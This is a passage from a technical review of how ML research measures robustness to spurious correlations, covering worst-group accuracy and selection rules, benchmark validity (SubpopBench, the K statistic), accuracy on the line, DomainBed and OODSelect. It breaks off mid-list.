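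6. Does the minimum hide a gain for the group that started out worst? On multilingual toxicity, one optimized prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. This gain of 6.1 points was significant. German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new minimum, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

7. Does the gain hold on another model? Marchenko and Somov took the four prompts with significant gains on the initially worst group and ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held.

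The optimized prompt made the model flag more comments, but that does not explain the gain in Amharic. At nearly the same rate of false alarms, the optimized prompt caught 85% of the toxic Amharic comments, while the best one-line edit caught 76%. The evidence that German got worse is weaker. The 95% interval for its change runs from −6.2 to −0.2 points, but the loss is not significant after correcting for testing six languages. The minimum across languages may have missed a real improvement in Amharic, or it may have reflected part of a real trade-off between Amharic and German.

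The next table shows the change on the initially worst group for each of the four prompts in the seventh check. APE and GEPA are two of the optimizers. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Prompt | Group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, first run | Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, second run | Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE | Verbatim | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
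| GEPA | Verbatim | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

Lucky selection on Gemma would explain gains that shrink towards zero on another model, but not three significant losses. More likely, the optimizers found prompts that corrected errors particular to Gemma. A general difference in ability is an unlikely explanation, because with the starting prompt the other two models had about the same accuracy as Gemma and did poorly on largely the same groups. However, the evidence comes from only four prompts, and all three models date from 2024 or 2025.

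Such results are hard to predict. Marchenko and Somov registered 18 predictions before their follow-up experiments. Five were right, nine were wrong and four were partly right.

### Choosing a model with group labels

Selection also happens before the final test. Developers try many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty on large weights) and stopping times, then keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is labelled data held out for this purpose. If they choose by worst-group accuracy, every validation example needs a group label, even when the training method uses no group labels.

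*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* showed in 2021 how much worst-group accuracy depends on the rule used to select a model. It compared seven training methods on four data sets, with 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and data set and five runs of each combination. Selecting models by worst-group validation accuracy gave ERM an average worst-group test accuracy of 73.5% over the four data sets, and group DRO 80.5%. Selecting by average validation accuracy instead lowered the seven methods' scores by 10.4 to 24.4 points, including 15.6 for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. For these two methods, the selection rule therefore made about twice as much difference as the choice of method.

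With this kind of selection, ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 41.1% in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiment with the usual settings. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but a score for "ERM" clearly means little without the selection rule. The practice continues. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, including those whose training methods need no group labels. This makes the comparison even, but it does not show how those methods would perform for someone who has no group labels at all. (Worst-class accuracy, which Yang and colleagues found useful for selection, needs only the ordinary labels.)

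Group labels help less when the validation set contains few minority examples. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, as a developer with scarce medical images might have to, and found that model selection became unreliable. For example, suppose fifty combinations of settings all produce models with a true accuracy of 80% on the smallest group, and the validation set has 20 examples of that group. If the models' errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one model gets 19 or 20 of them right. That model's measured accuracy would be at least 95%, even though its true accuracy is the same 80% as the others'.

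Small details of the selection rule can also determine whether the chosen prompt shows a significant gain. Marchenko and Somov applied 72 selection rules to the same finished set of MultiNLI prompts, and half of the rules penalized prompts longer than 300 words. The rules without this penalty picked a prompt with a significant worst-group gain 75% of the time on average, while the rules with it never did. The best prompt had 554 words, and the penalty lowered its score by more than the difference between the best and worst prompts.

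### Steadier substitutes for the minimum

An alternative is to track the accuracy of a single group, chosen before seeing the test results, which avoids the bias from taking a minimum. Marchenko and Somov tracked the group with the lowest score under the starting prompt. This group's gain is never smaller than the gain in worst-group accuracy, because both start from the same score and the new minimum is at most the group's new score. Picking the group on the same test data inflates its gain slightly, by less than a twentieth in this study.

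The gain on a fixed group doesn't show whether other groups were harmed, so they recommend also reporting the gain in the minimum across groups. The two gains can rank prompts differently. Of the two GEPA prompts for multilingual toxicity, the one with the larger gain on Amharic (6.1 points against 5.5) had the smaller gain in the minimum (2.4 against 3.4).

Another option is to average accuracy over the few lowest-scoring groups. Mussard and colleagues tested this as a rule for choosing hyperparameters. They redrew photographs in various visual styles and paired each class mainly with one style in training, so that style became a distractor. Eight classes and eight styles gave 64 groups. They trained on equal numbers of examples from every group and chose the hyperparameters by either accuracy on the worst group or mean accuracy on the worst three. They scored both methods by worst-group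 accuracy.

With 64 groups, the mean of the worst three was the better rule on five of six data sets. The improvement was large for birds (from 84.2% to 94.2%) and plants (from 59.5% to 66.9%), but only about one point for aeroplanes, which is within the error. For dogs, the result was slightly worse. With 16 groups, the new rule was better on only three of the six.

Plain average accuracy also beat worst-group accuracy as a selection rule on four of the six data sets with 64 groups. The validation sets here were balanced across groups, so average accuracy already gave small groups as much weight as large ones. This may explain the apparent contradiction with the 2021 result. Building a balanced validation set requires group labels.

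The mean of the worst quarter of groups averages the two lowest of eight or ten groups, but with six groups it is just the minimum. Averaging reduces the downward bias without removing it. In the example where all eight groups have a true accuracy of 80%, the expected value is 76.0% for the minimum, 76.8% for the mean of the worst quarter and 77.4% for the mean of the worst three.

To compare how well such measures replicate, Marchenko and Somov repeatedly split each test in two. They looked for pairs of prompts whose scores differed by more than the margin of error on one half, and checked whether the difference held on the other half.

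| Share of differences that held | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 60.3% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 68.5% | 92.9% | same as the minimum |
| Mean over all groups | 89.0% | 97.1% | 94.8% |

The mean over all groups replicates best, but it doesn't measure performance on the worst group. A smoothed minimum, which gives low groups extra weight rather than counting only the lowest, has the same problem. On CivilComments it replicated about as well as the mean, but it ranked the prompts almost exactly as the mean did, with a correlation of at least 0.96, while its correlation with the actual minimum was at most 0.69. The mean of the worst quarter worked well on MultiNLI. It agreed closely with the minimum and replicated better, because the prompts there tended to raise or lower all genres together.

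## Do spurious-correlation benchmarks agree on which methods are best?

Even if a method's gain on one benchmark is too large to be luck, it may disappear on another. Research on spurious correlations relies on a few benchmarks that differ in their labels, distractors and the combinations they leave out of training. The table describes the main ones besides Waterbirds.

| Benchmark | Label | Distractor | Every combination in training? |
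|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | Yes; smallest group 1,387 of 162,770 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless comment | Which of eight identities it mentions | Yes; smallest group 1,003 of 148,304 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word | Yes; smallest group 1,521 of 206,175 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | Yes; smallest group 196 of 2,276 |
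| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object, plant and animal | Six settings, such as grass, rock and water | No |
| Coloured MNIST | Handwritten digits, sorted into two or more classes | Colour of the digit | Yes, but mismatched colours are rare |
| Spawrious | Four dog breeds | Six backgrounds | No; the test has only new combinations |

Some test combinations in NICO++ and Spawrious have no training examples. A model therefore has to extrapolate to them in the strict sense, and giving rare groups more weight cannot help.

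For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated about 152,000 pictures of dogs with a text-to-image model. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background in training, and a few pictures of every breed share another one. In the hard setting, most bulldogs appear in the jungle and most dachshunds in the mountains, but the test shows bulldogs only in the mountains. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two different ones, and the test swaps the backgrounds between the pairs. The background of a training picture therefore only narrows the breed down to two, so a model must learn something about the dogs even if it also relies on the background. Every method scored 98% or 99% on new pictures from the training distribution, but none reached 70% on the hardest many-to-many test.

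### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to compare 20 training methods on 12 data sets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each method and data set, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, then trained three times with the best combination. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

They distinguish four ways in which the mix of groups can differ between training and test:

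- Spurious correlation: the attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: the test contains attribute values that never appear in training, at least for some labels.

The first three have a simple interpretation in terms of probabilities. Suppose an input *x* consists of core features *c*, such as the shape of a bird, and an attribute *a*, such as the background. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of label *y* is

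P(*y* | *x*) = [P(*c* | *y*) / P(*c*)] × [P(*a* | *y*, *c*) / P(*a* | *c*)] × P(*y*)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should stay the same in the test data. Spurious correlation and attribute imbalance distort the second factor, and class imbalance distorts the third.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the correct multiplier is 1. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, so the data set combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance. Most real data sets also combine several types of shift.

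Yang and colleagues found that methods consistently outperformed ERM under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but improved on it little under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalization. Retraining only the final layer of an ERM model on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on data sets with mainly spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with mainly class imbalance. It did not change accuracy under attribute imbalance, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points under attribute generalization. A method's average over a set of benchmarks therefore depends heavily on which types of shift the set contains.

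Benchmarks also differ in whether a gain in worst-group accuracy makes other measures worse. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lowest precision for either label fell from 76.4% to 61.5%, and the average error in the model's confidence rose from 3.3 to 8.0 points. On Waterbirds, the method with the highest worst-group accuracy raised it from 69.1% to 91.0%, raised the lowest precision from 60.7% to 77.5% and reduced the error in confidence from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Yang and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision fundamental, but their own Waterbirds results don't show it.

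### Different winners on different benchmarks

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used the published SubpopBench scores to check whether benchmarks favour the same methods. For each pair of benchmarks, they correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++.

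Deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. DFR trains a network by ERM, freezes everything but the last layer and refits that layer on validation data, with equal weight for each group. It scored 91.0% on Waterbirds but 23.7% on NICO++, where ERM scored 37.6%. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on the two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so saturation does not explain the reversal.

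DFR's poor result on NICO++ is probably real, since its average accuracy there was also about nine points below ERM's. One likely cause is that DFR had to refit a layer for 60 classes with only about 25 validation images per combination.

The rest of the NICO++ ranking is less trustworthy. NICO++ has 60 classes and six settings, which make 360 groups averaging about 50 test images, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several hundred noisy scores. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three of their runs, which would be unlikely unless the worst group had only a few test images, so some differences between methods may depend on one or two images.

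Even on the same benchmark, the best method can change when the methods are retrained. Bell and colleagues retrained the methods with Yang and colleagues' procedure. DFR remained the best method on CelebA, and group DRO on MultiNLI, but the best method changed on the other four benchmarks in this table.

| Benchmark | Best method in the published scores | Best method in the new runs |
|---|---|---|
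| Waterbirds | DFR, 91.0% | LISA, 87.0% |
| CivilComments | LISA, 73.7% | Group DRO, 72.5% |
| MetaShift | MMD, 85.9% | ReSample, 80.0% |
| NICO++ | CRT, 43.3% | Focal, 37.8% |

LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples, MMD makes the features of different groups statistically similar, and ReSample draws every group equally often. CRT retrains the last layer on balanced data, and Focal gives less weight to easy examples. The published scores came from models selected by test-set accuracy, while Bell and colleagues selected theirs on validation data, so the selection rule may explain part of the change. Focal's win on NICO++ is especially doubtful because it was slightly worse than ERM there in the published scores.

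The choice of network also affects how methods rank. Lynch and colleagues tested six methods on Spawrious with a smaller and a larger network of the same type. MMD-AAE, which also makes the features of different groups similar, did best on average with the smaller network, at 71.9%. With the larger one it scored 70.2%, almost the same as ERM, while every other method improved.

A low correlation between two benchmarks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how consistent each benchmark's own rankings are across separate evaluations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of how 56 benchmarks rank AI models, compared its rankings with those from HELM, an existing collection of evaluation results. On ten shared benchmarks, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, the average was only 0.25, probably because the prompt formats differed.

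### Three tests of validity

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the property it is supposed to measure. For these benchmarks, that property is a method's ability to stop a model from relying on a spurious correlation. Nobody has an independent measurement of that ability to compare with benchmark scores, so Bell and colleagues propose three indirect tests.

1. Standard training should fail. A model trained by ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, or there is nothing for a method to fix. The measure is the standard deviation of the ERM model's accuracy across groups.

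2. The benchmark should tell methods apart. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

3. Similar benchmarks should agree. Two benchmarks that pose a similar problem should favour the same methods, and two that pose different problems may disagree.

The third test needs a way to decide which benchmarks are similar. Mutual information, the usual measure of how strongly a label and an attribute go together, depends only on how often each combination occurs. It would be the same for Waterbirds if random noise replaced every background, although a model could then no longer use the background. Bell and colleagues wanted a measure that also reflects how easily a model learns the distractor and how easily it learns the label. Their statistic *K* compares two models on the worst test group:

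*K* = log [ P(correct labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | inputs, ERM model) ]

The models use the same type of network, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Training the reweighted model involves multiplying the loss on each example by the size of the training set divided by the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a landbird on land gets a weight of about 1.4, and a waterbird on land gets about 86. A high *K* means the reweighted model predicts the worst group's labels much better than the ERM model does.

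The formula refers to the labels of the whole group, but the published values are so small that they make sense only as averages per example. On that reading, and with natural logarithms, *K* is the ERM model's average loss on the worst group minus the reweighted model's. CelebA's *K* of 2.39 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 11 times as much probability as the ERM model. For Waterbirds (*K* = 1.32), the factor is about 3.7. MultiNLI and NICO++ have negative values, −0.15 and −0.47, so the reweighted model did slightly worse than ERM on their worst groups.

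Bell and colleagues checked *K* on altered data. In Waterbirds and CelebA, *K* rose when they strengthened the link between label and distractor. In Waterbirds, it also rose when they added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also made two new benchmarks, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants. Citybirds pastes the birds onto urban and rural scenes and has the same *K* as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as a distractor that is very hard to recognize, and its *K* is only 0.22.

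For the third test, they plotted each benchmark's correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in *K*. If a benchmark is valid, its agreement with the others should weaken as the difference grows. The correlation with Waterbirds falls by about 0.41 per unit of difference in *K*, while the correlation with MultiNLI has essentially no trend.

The next table gives the results for all eleven benchmarks. In CheXpert, the task is deciding whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and the attributes are race and gender. ImageNetBG has nine classes of photographs with varied backgrounds.

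| Benchmark | *K* | Ratio of probabilities | Spread across groups under ERM | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 10.9 | 23.6 points | Yes |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 3.9 | 31.5 points | Yes |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 3.7 | 12.7 points | Yes |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 3.7 | 15.6 points | Yes |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 2.7 | 19.4 points | Yes |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 2.2 | 35.7 points | Yes |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 1.2 | 6.5 points | No; fails the third test |
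| MetaShift | 0.18 | 1.2 | 9.8 points | Yes |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.7 points | No; fails all three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 0.9 | 10.8 points | No; fails the third test |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.6 | 11.1 points | Yes |

The tests have no fixed pass marks. ImageNetBG fails the second test with a spread of 2.2 points across methods, while MetaShift and Animals vs. Plants pass it with just under 3.0. Animals vs. Plants also passes the first test, although Bell and colleagues designed it to have no usable spurious correlation. The first test evidently detects any group that is harder than the others, whatever the reason, so judging a benchmark depends mostly on the third test and on *K*.

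### Problems with *K*

*K* is supposed to measure how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task, but it also responds to class imbalance, because giving every group equal weight also balances the labels. CheXpert has a slightly higher *K* than Waterbirds, even though race and gender carry almost no information about its labels (the mutual information is below 0.001, compared with 0.37 for Waterbirds). But about 90% of its X-rays have the same label, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, balancing the labels without using race or gender raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%. CheXpert's high *K* therefore probably reflects the rare label much more than a spurious correlation.

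A low *K* is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the distractor does little harm or that reweighting does little to fix the harm. In the published SubpopBench scores for MultiNLI, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy only from 66.8% to 68.8%, while group DRO reached 76.0%, so the slightly negative *K* is weak evidence that negation words do not matter. The problem is more basic on NICO++, where some combinations have no training examples to reweight. If such a combination is the worst group, *K* could be low even for a model that relies entirely on the background.

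Bell and colleagues recomputed *K* with group DRO instead of reweighting, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 across all their benchmarks and altered data sets. Even with a correlation that high, *K* for a single benchmark like MultiNLI could still differ considerably between the two versions. Bell and colleagues also found that *K* barely depended on the learning rate or batch size.

The gap between ordinary and group-aware training depends on how the network was pretrained. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on Waterbirds after pretraining it on different collections of photographs. With about 1.2 million pretraining images, worst-group accuracy was 51.2% for ERM and 80.4% for DFR, a gap of 29 points. With 3.6 billion images from Instagram, the scores were 82.7% and 87.5%, and the gap shrank to about five points. *K* would presumably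 shrink too, so the published value of 1.32 describes Waterbirds only for a particular ResNet-50.

Bell and colleagues themselves say that *K* is specific to a model, so values from ResNet-50 and BERT are not comparable. This weakens their verdicts on the two text benchmarks. With only CivilComments and MultiNLI using BERT, a trend over several benchmarks has to include image benchmarks, whose *K* comes from a different network. The evidence that CivilComments passes the third test and MultiNLI fails it is therefore weak. (They do not blame MultiNLI, whose creators never meant it as a test of spurious correlations.)

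*K* also needs accurate attribute labels. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, *K* became less able to detect the spurious correlation. ImageNetBG has no attribute labels in SubpopBench, so its "groups" are the nine classes. The tiny spread across them shows that the classes are about equally easy, but it doesn't show whether models rely on the backgrounds.

The third test would be indirect even if *K* were perfect. Two benchmarks can agree because both measure the right thing or because they share the same flaw. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest scores on the third test, but they contain the same birds in groups of the same size, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence. The test is also somewhat circular, because *K* compares ERM with reweighting, and both are among the methods being ranked. Benchmarks with similar values of *K* will tend to put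 those two methods in a similar order, along with the many other methods that work by balancing the data.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest a use for *K* that does not depend on *K* measuring only spurious correlation. Someone with a new data set can compute its *K*, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best there. They tried this on eight data sets, treating each in turn as the new one. One was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from different regions of the world.

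They compared this recipe with two simpler ones. Averaging over all benchmarks always selects group DRO, and averaging over only the valid benchmarks always selects ReSample. The table gives worst-group accuracy on each new data set.

| New data set | Group DRO | ReSample | Closest benchmark | Best method there, tried on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | CheXpert | 87.4% |
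| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | Citybirds | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | Waterbirds | 88.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | Waterbirds | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | Coloured MNIST | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | MetaShift | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | Citybirds | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | NICO++ | 59.3% |

The method chosen from the closest benchmark was best or tied for best on five of the eight data sets. But most of the gains were small, and the loss on MetaShift was large. Averaged over all eight, the recipe beat group DRO by about 0.3 points but did about half a point worse than using ReSample every time. Sampling groups equally is also simpler, and Bell and colleagues found it consistently strong across benchmarks, along with reweighting, group DRO and CRT.

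### What researchers still use, and how high the scores are

The older benchmarks remain standard. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses ten data sets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, CivilComments, MultiNLI, Coloured MNIST and a version of NICO. It also uses three versions of UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can be distractors. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and Coloured MNIST. In November 2026, Octadion and colleagues listed as a limitation that they relied on two image benchmarks with only two labels each. CelebA is still widely used, although Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking, because its labels treat gender as binary and come from annotators' impressions of a face.

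Methods have little room left to improve on Waterbirds and CelebA. Wang and colleagues collected published worst-group accuracies for 13 earlier methods and added their own method, ProME. ProME infers groups during training and refits the last layer on validation data with group labels.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
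| Best earlier method | 92.9% | 89.8% | 72.2% |
| ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

Since Group DRO was introduced in 2019, the best score has risen by less than two points on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA. The top methods' scores are too close to rank them. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about one point, five times the difference between ProME and the best earlier method. CelebA's test set has about 170 blond men if their share is the same as in the training set, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. The labelling mistakes in Waterbirds also limit how high a good model can score.

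CivilComments still separates the methods, and ProME's gain of 6.5 points is much larger than any recent gain on the two image benchmarks. However, the earlier scores come from other papers with their own training procedures, which can make a large difference. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026), which also copies many scores from earlier work, lists ERM at 63.3% on Waterbirds, nearly 12 points below Wang and colleagues' figure. It lists EIIL, a method that infers groups from the training data, at 87.3%, while Wang and colleagues list it at 78.7%. Both differences are larger than ProME's gain on CivilComments.

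The amount of training data also affects how well a benchmark separates methods. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM trained on 500 examples of Coloured MNIST scored 69.0% out of distribution, while a method that discourages the network from encoding colour scored 74.5%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90.0% and 91.5%. The paper also suggests that Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST favour methods that use group information because the distractors in these benchmarks are simple and change sharply between training and test, and that subtler shifts would favour these methods less.

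Newer or less familiar data sets produce different results. Garg and colleagues included ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear next to many of the benign lesions. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On the whole test set, ERM scored 0.957 and group DRO 0.933. On the images without patches, their scores were almost the same, at 0.922 and 0.923. DFR is among the best methods on Waterbirds, but Delzer and Bender tested it on a data set called Squares with very few minority examples for validation. Its average accuracy across groups was 52.1%, compared with 51.1% for the uncorrected model. CFKD, which needs no group labels, reached 94.5%.

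## Do distribution-shift benchmarks penalise reliance on spurious features?

Waterbirds and similar benchmarks rank methods differently, but each contains a distractor that its designers know about. Distribution-shift benchmarks often have no known distractor. They test models on data from a source absent from training, such as a new hospital, without specifying which correlations change. A model that relies on a spurious feature loses accuracy on such a test only if the feature is much less useful there than in training. This apparently isn't the case on many standard benchmarks, at least when accuracy is averaged over the whole test set.

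### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each in and out of distribution. Out-of-distribution accuracy was usually lower, but on many data sets the two accuracies rose together so regularly that one predicted the other. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line.

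The line is straight only after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. For some shifts, Miller and colleagues conjecture that every model trained by ERM satisfies the following relation to within one percentage point:

out-of-distribution accuracy ≈ Φ( *slope* × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + *offset* )

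For example, with a slope of 0.7 and no offset, in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% correspond to out-of-distribution accuracies of 72.2%, 87.5% and 94.8%.

The fit is often very close. On ImageNet-V2, a test set made by repeating the procedure used to collect ImageNet's photographs, the line explains 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. On satellite images from later years, it explains 98.4%. More training data, longer training and different hyperparameters moved models along the line rather than off it.

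Many researchers have inferred that spurious correlations are rare in practice, because the best models in distribution are usually also among the best out of distribution. A model that exploits a spurious correlation should gain accuracy in distribution and lose it elsewhere. If this happened often, the best models in distribution would often be among the worst out of distribution.

Miller and colleagues themselves drew narrower conclusions and reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from the new hospital.

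Their mathematical explanation also shows where the inference could fail. In their model, each class is a cloud of points in a space with *d* dimensions, and the shift shrinks or stretches the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction any given classifier uses, so the move hardly affects any classifier. Deviations from the line therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*. The proof requires the direction of the move to be independent of the trained models, so it does not cover the reversal of a spurious correlation, which is a shift along a direction the models use.

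### DomainBed

A second finding seemed to support the same inference. In domain generalization, a learner trains on data from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is tested on a domain it has not seen. Researchers had claimed that dozens of specialised methods beat ERM on this task. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ERM with eight of these methods on DomainBed, a common test they built from seven image data sets. They trained 45,900 networks, tuned every method equally and selected models in three ways. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

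One exception is not visible in the averages. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. The table compares it with ERM on Coloured MNIST, where the colour of a digit is the distractor.

| Data used to choose the model | ERM, average | Best other method, average | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
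| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When test-domain data were used to choose the model, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Coloured MNIST but did 1.8 points worse on average on the other six data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven where changing the domain changes how images relate to labels. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether a method stops a model from using a spurious feature. Without test-domain data, IRM's advantage mostly disappeared, since validation data from the training domains contain the same misleading colours.

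*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, crediting ERM's strong results to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and saying that some rival methods might also benefit from these changes.

### When a test can detect reliance on a bad feature

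In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain both findings differently. If using every correlation in the training data still raises accuracy on the test, the test cannot reveal the harm in relying on the spurious ones. They call such a benchmark misspecified.

This can easily happen. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and a model sees two measurements. In training, each measurement equals the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the test, the first measurement is unchanged, but the second equals *m* times the label plus the same kind of noise. A model that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time in both settings. The most accurate model in training predicts the sign of the two measurements' sum. Its accuracy is 92.1% in training and Φ((1 + *m*)/√2) in the test,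 where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Second measurement in the test | First measurement only | Both measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (*m* = 1) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Half as strong (*m* = 0.5) | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Uninformative (*m* = 0) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Reversed (*m* = −1) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The second measurement can lose more than half its strength before relying on it does any harm. The two models perform equally well at *m* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

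In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo give a condition of the same form for a well-specified benchmark: the non-causal correlation must either reverse out of distribution or become weak enough relative to the noise. They argue that a benchmark meeting this condition should not show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

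Reversing a spurious correlation in the test data is not enough to penalise reliance on it if the training data also contain the reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example from Coloured MNIST. Colour usually agrees with the label in two domains and usually disagrees in a third, so models that learned to use colour do very badly on the third. Adding another domain where colour agrees with the label left a wide performance gap between the worst domain and the typical one, while adding one where it disagrees made the gap much smaller.

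*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If most patients with collapsed lungs in a new hospital's test set also have tubes, the model will score well there and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

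Salaudeen and his co-authors found accuracy on the line in many of the data sets they checked from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of more realistic shifts. They recommend prioritising benchmarks without it. They also advise against averaging results across data sets, a practice that hid IRM's gain on Coloured MNIST.

Accuracy on the line is a reason to doubt a benchmark, but it doesn't prove the benchmark is misspecified, because models also differ in general quality. In the example above, suppose a better model extracts the first measurement with half the noise and again weights both measurements optimally for the training data. Its accuracy is 98.7% in training and 91.0% when the second measurement reverses, compared with 92.1% and 50.0% for the original model, so the two accuracies rise together. Yet the reversal still penalises both models, since the better one would have scored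 97.7% using the first measurement alone. Whether a benchmark shows accuracy on the line therefore depends partly on which models evaluators compare.

### OODSelect

A test set can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search for such examples with a method called OODSelect in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025). An invented example with three models and six test images illustrates the idea.

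| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Images 1–4 | Images 5–6 | All six images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 of 4 right | 2 of 2 right | 33% |
| B | 90% | 2 of 4 right | 1 of 2 right | 50% |
| C | 95% | 4 of 4 right | 0 of 2 right | 67% |

Over all six images, the models keep their order. On images 5 and 6, the order reverses. OODSelect looks for sets like images 5 and 6 in four steps:

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the same in-distribution data. The number ranged from 710 to 4,200 per data set. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out in-distribution data and apply the probit transform.
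2. Build a matrix with one row per model and one column per out-of-distribution example. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the example correctly and 0 if it does not.
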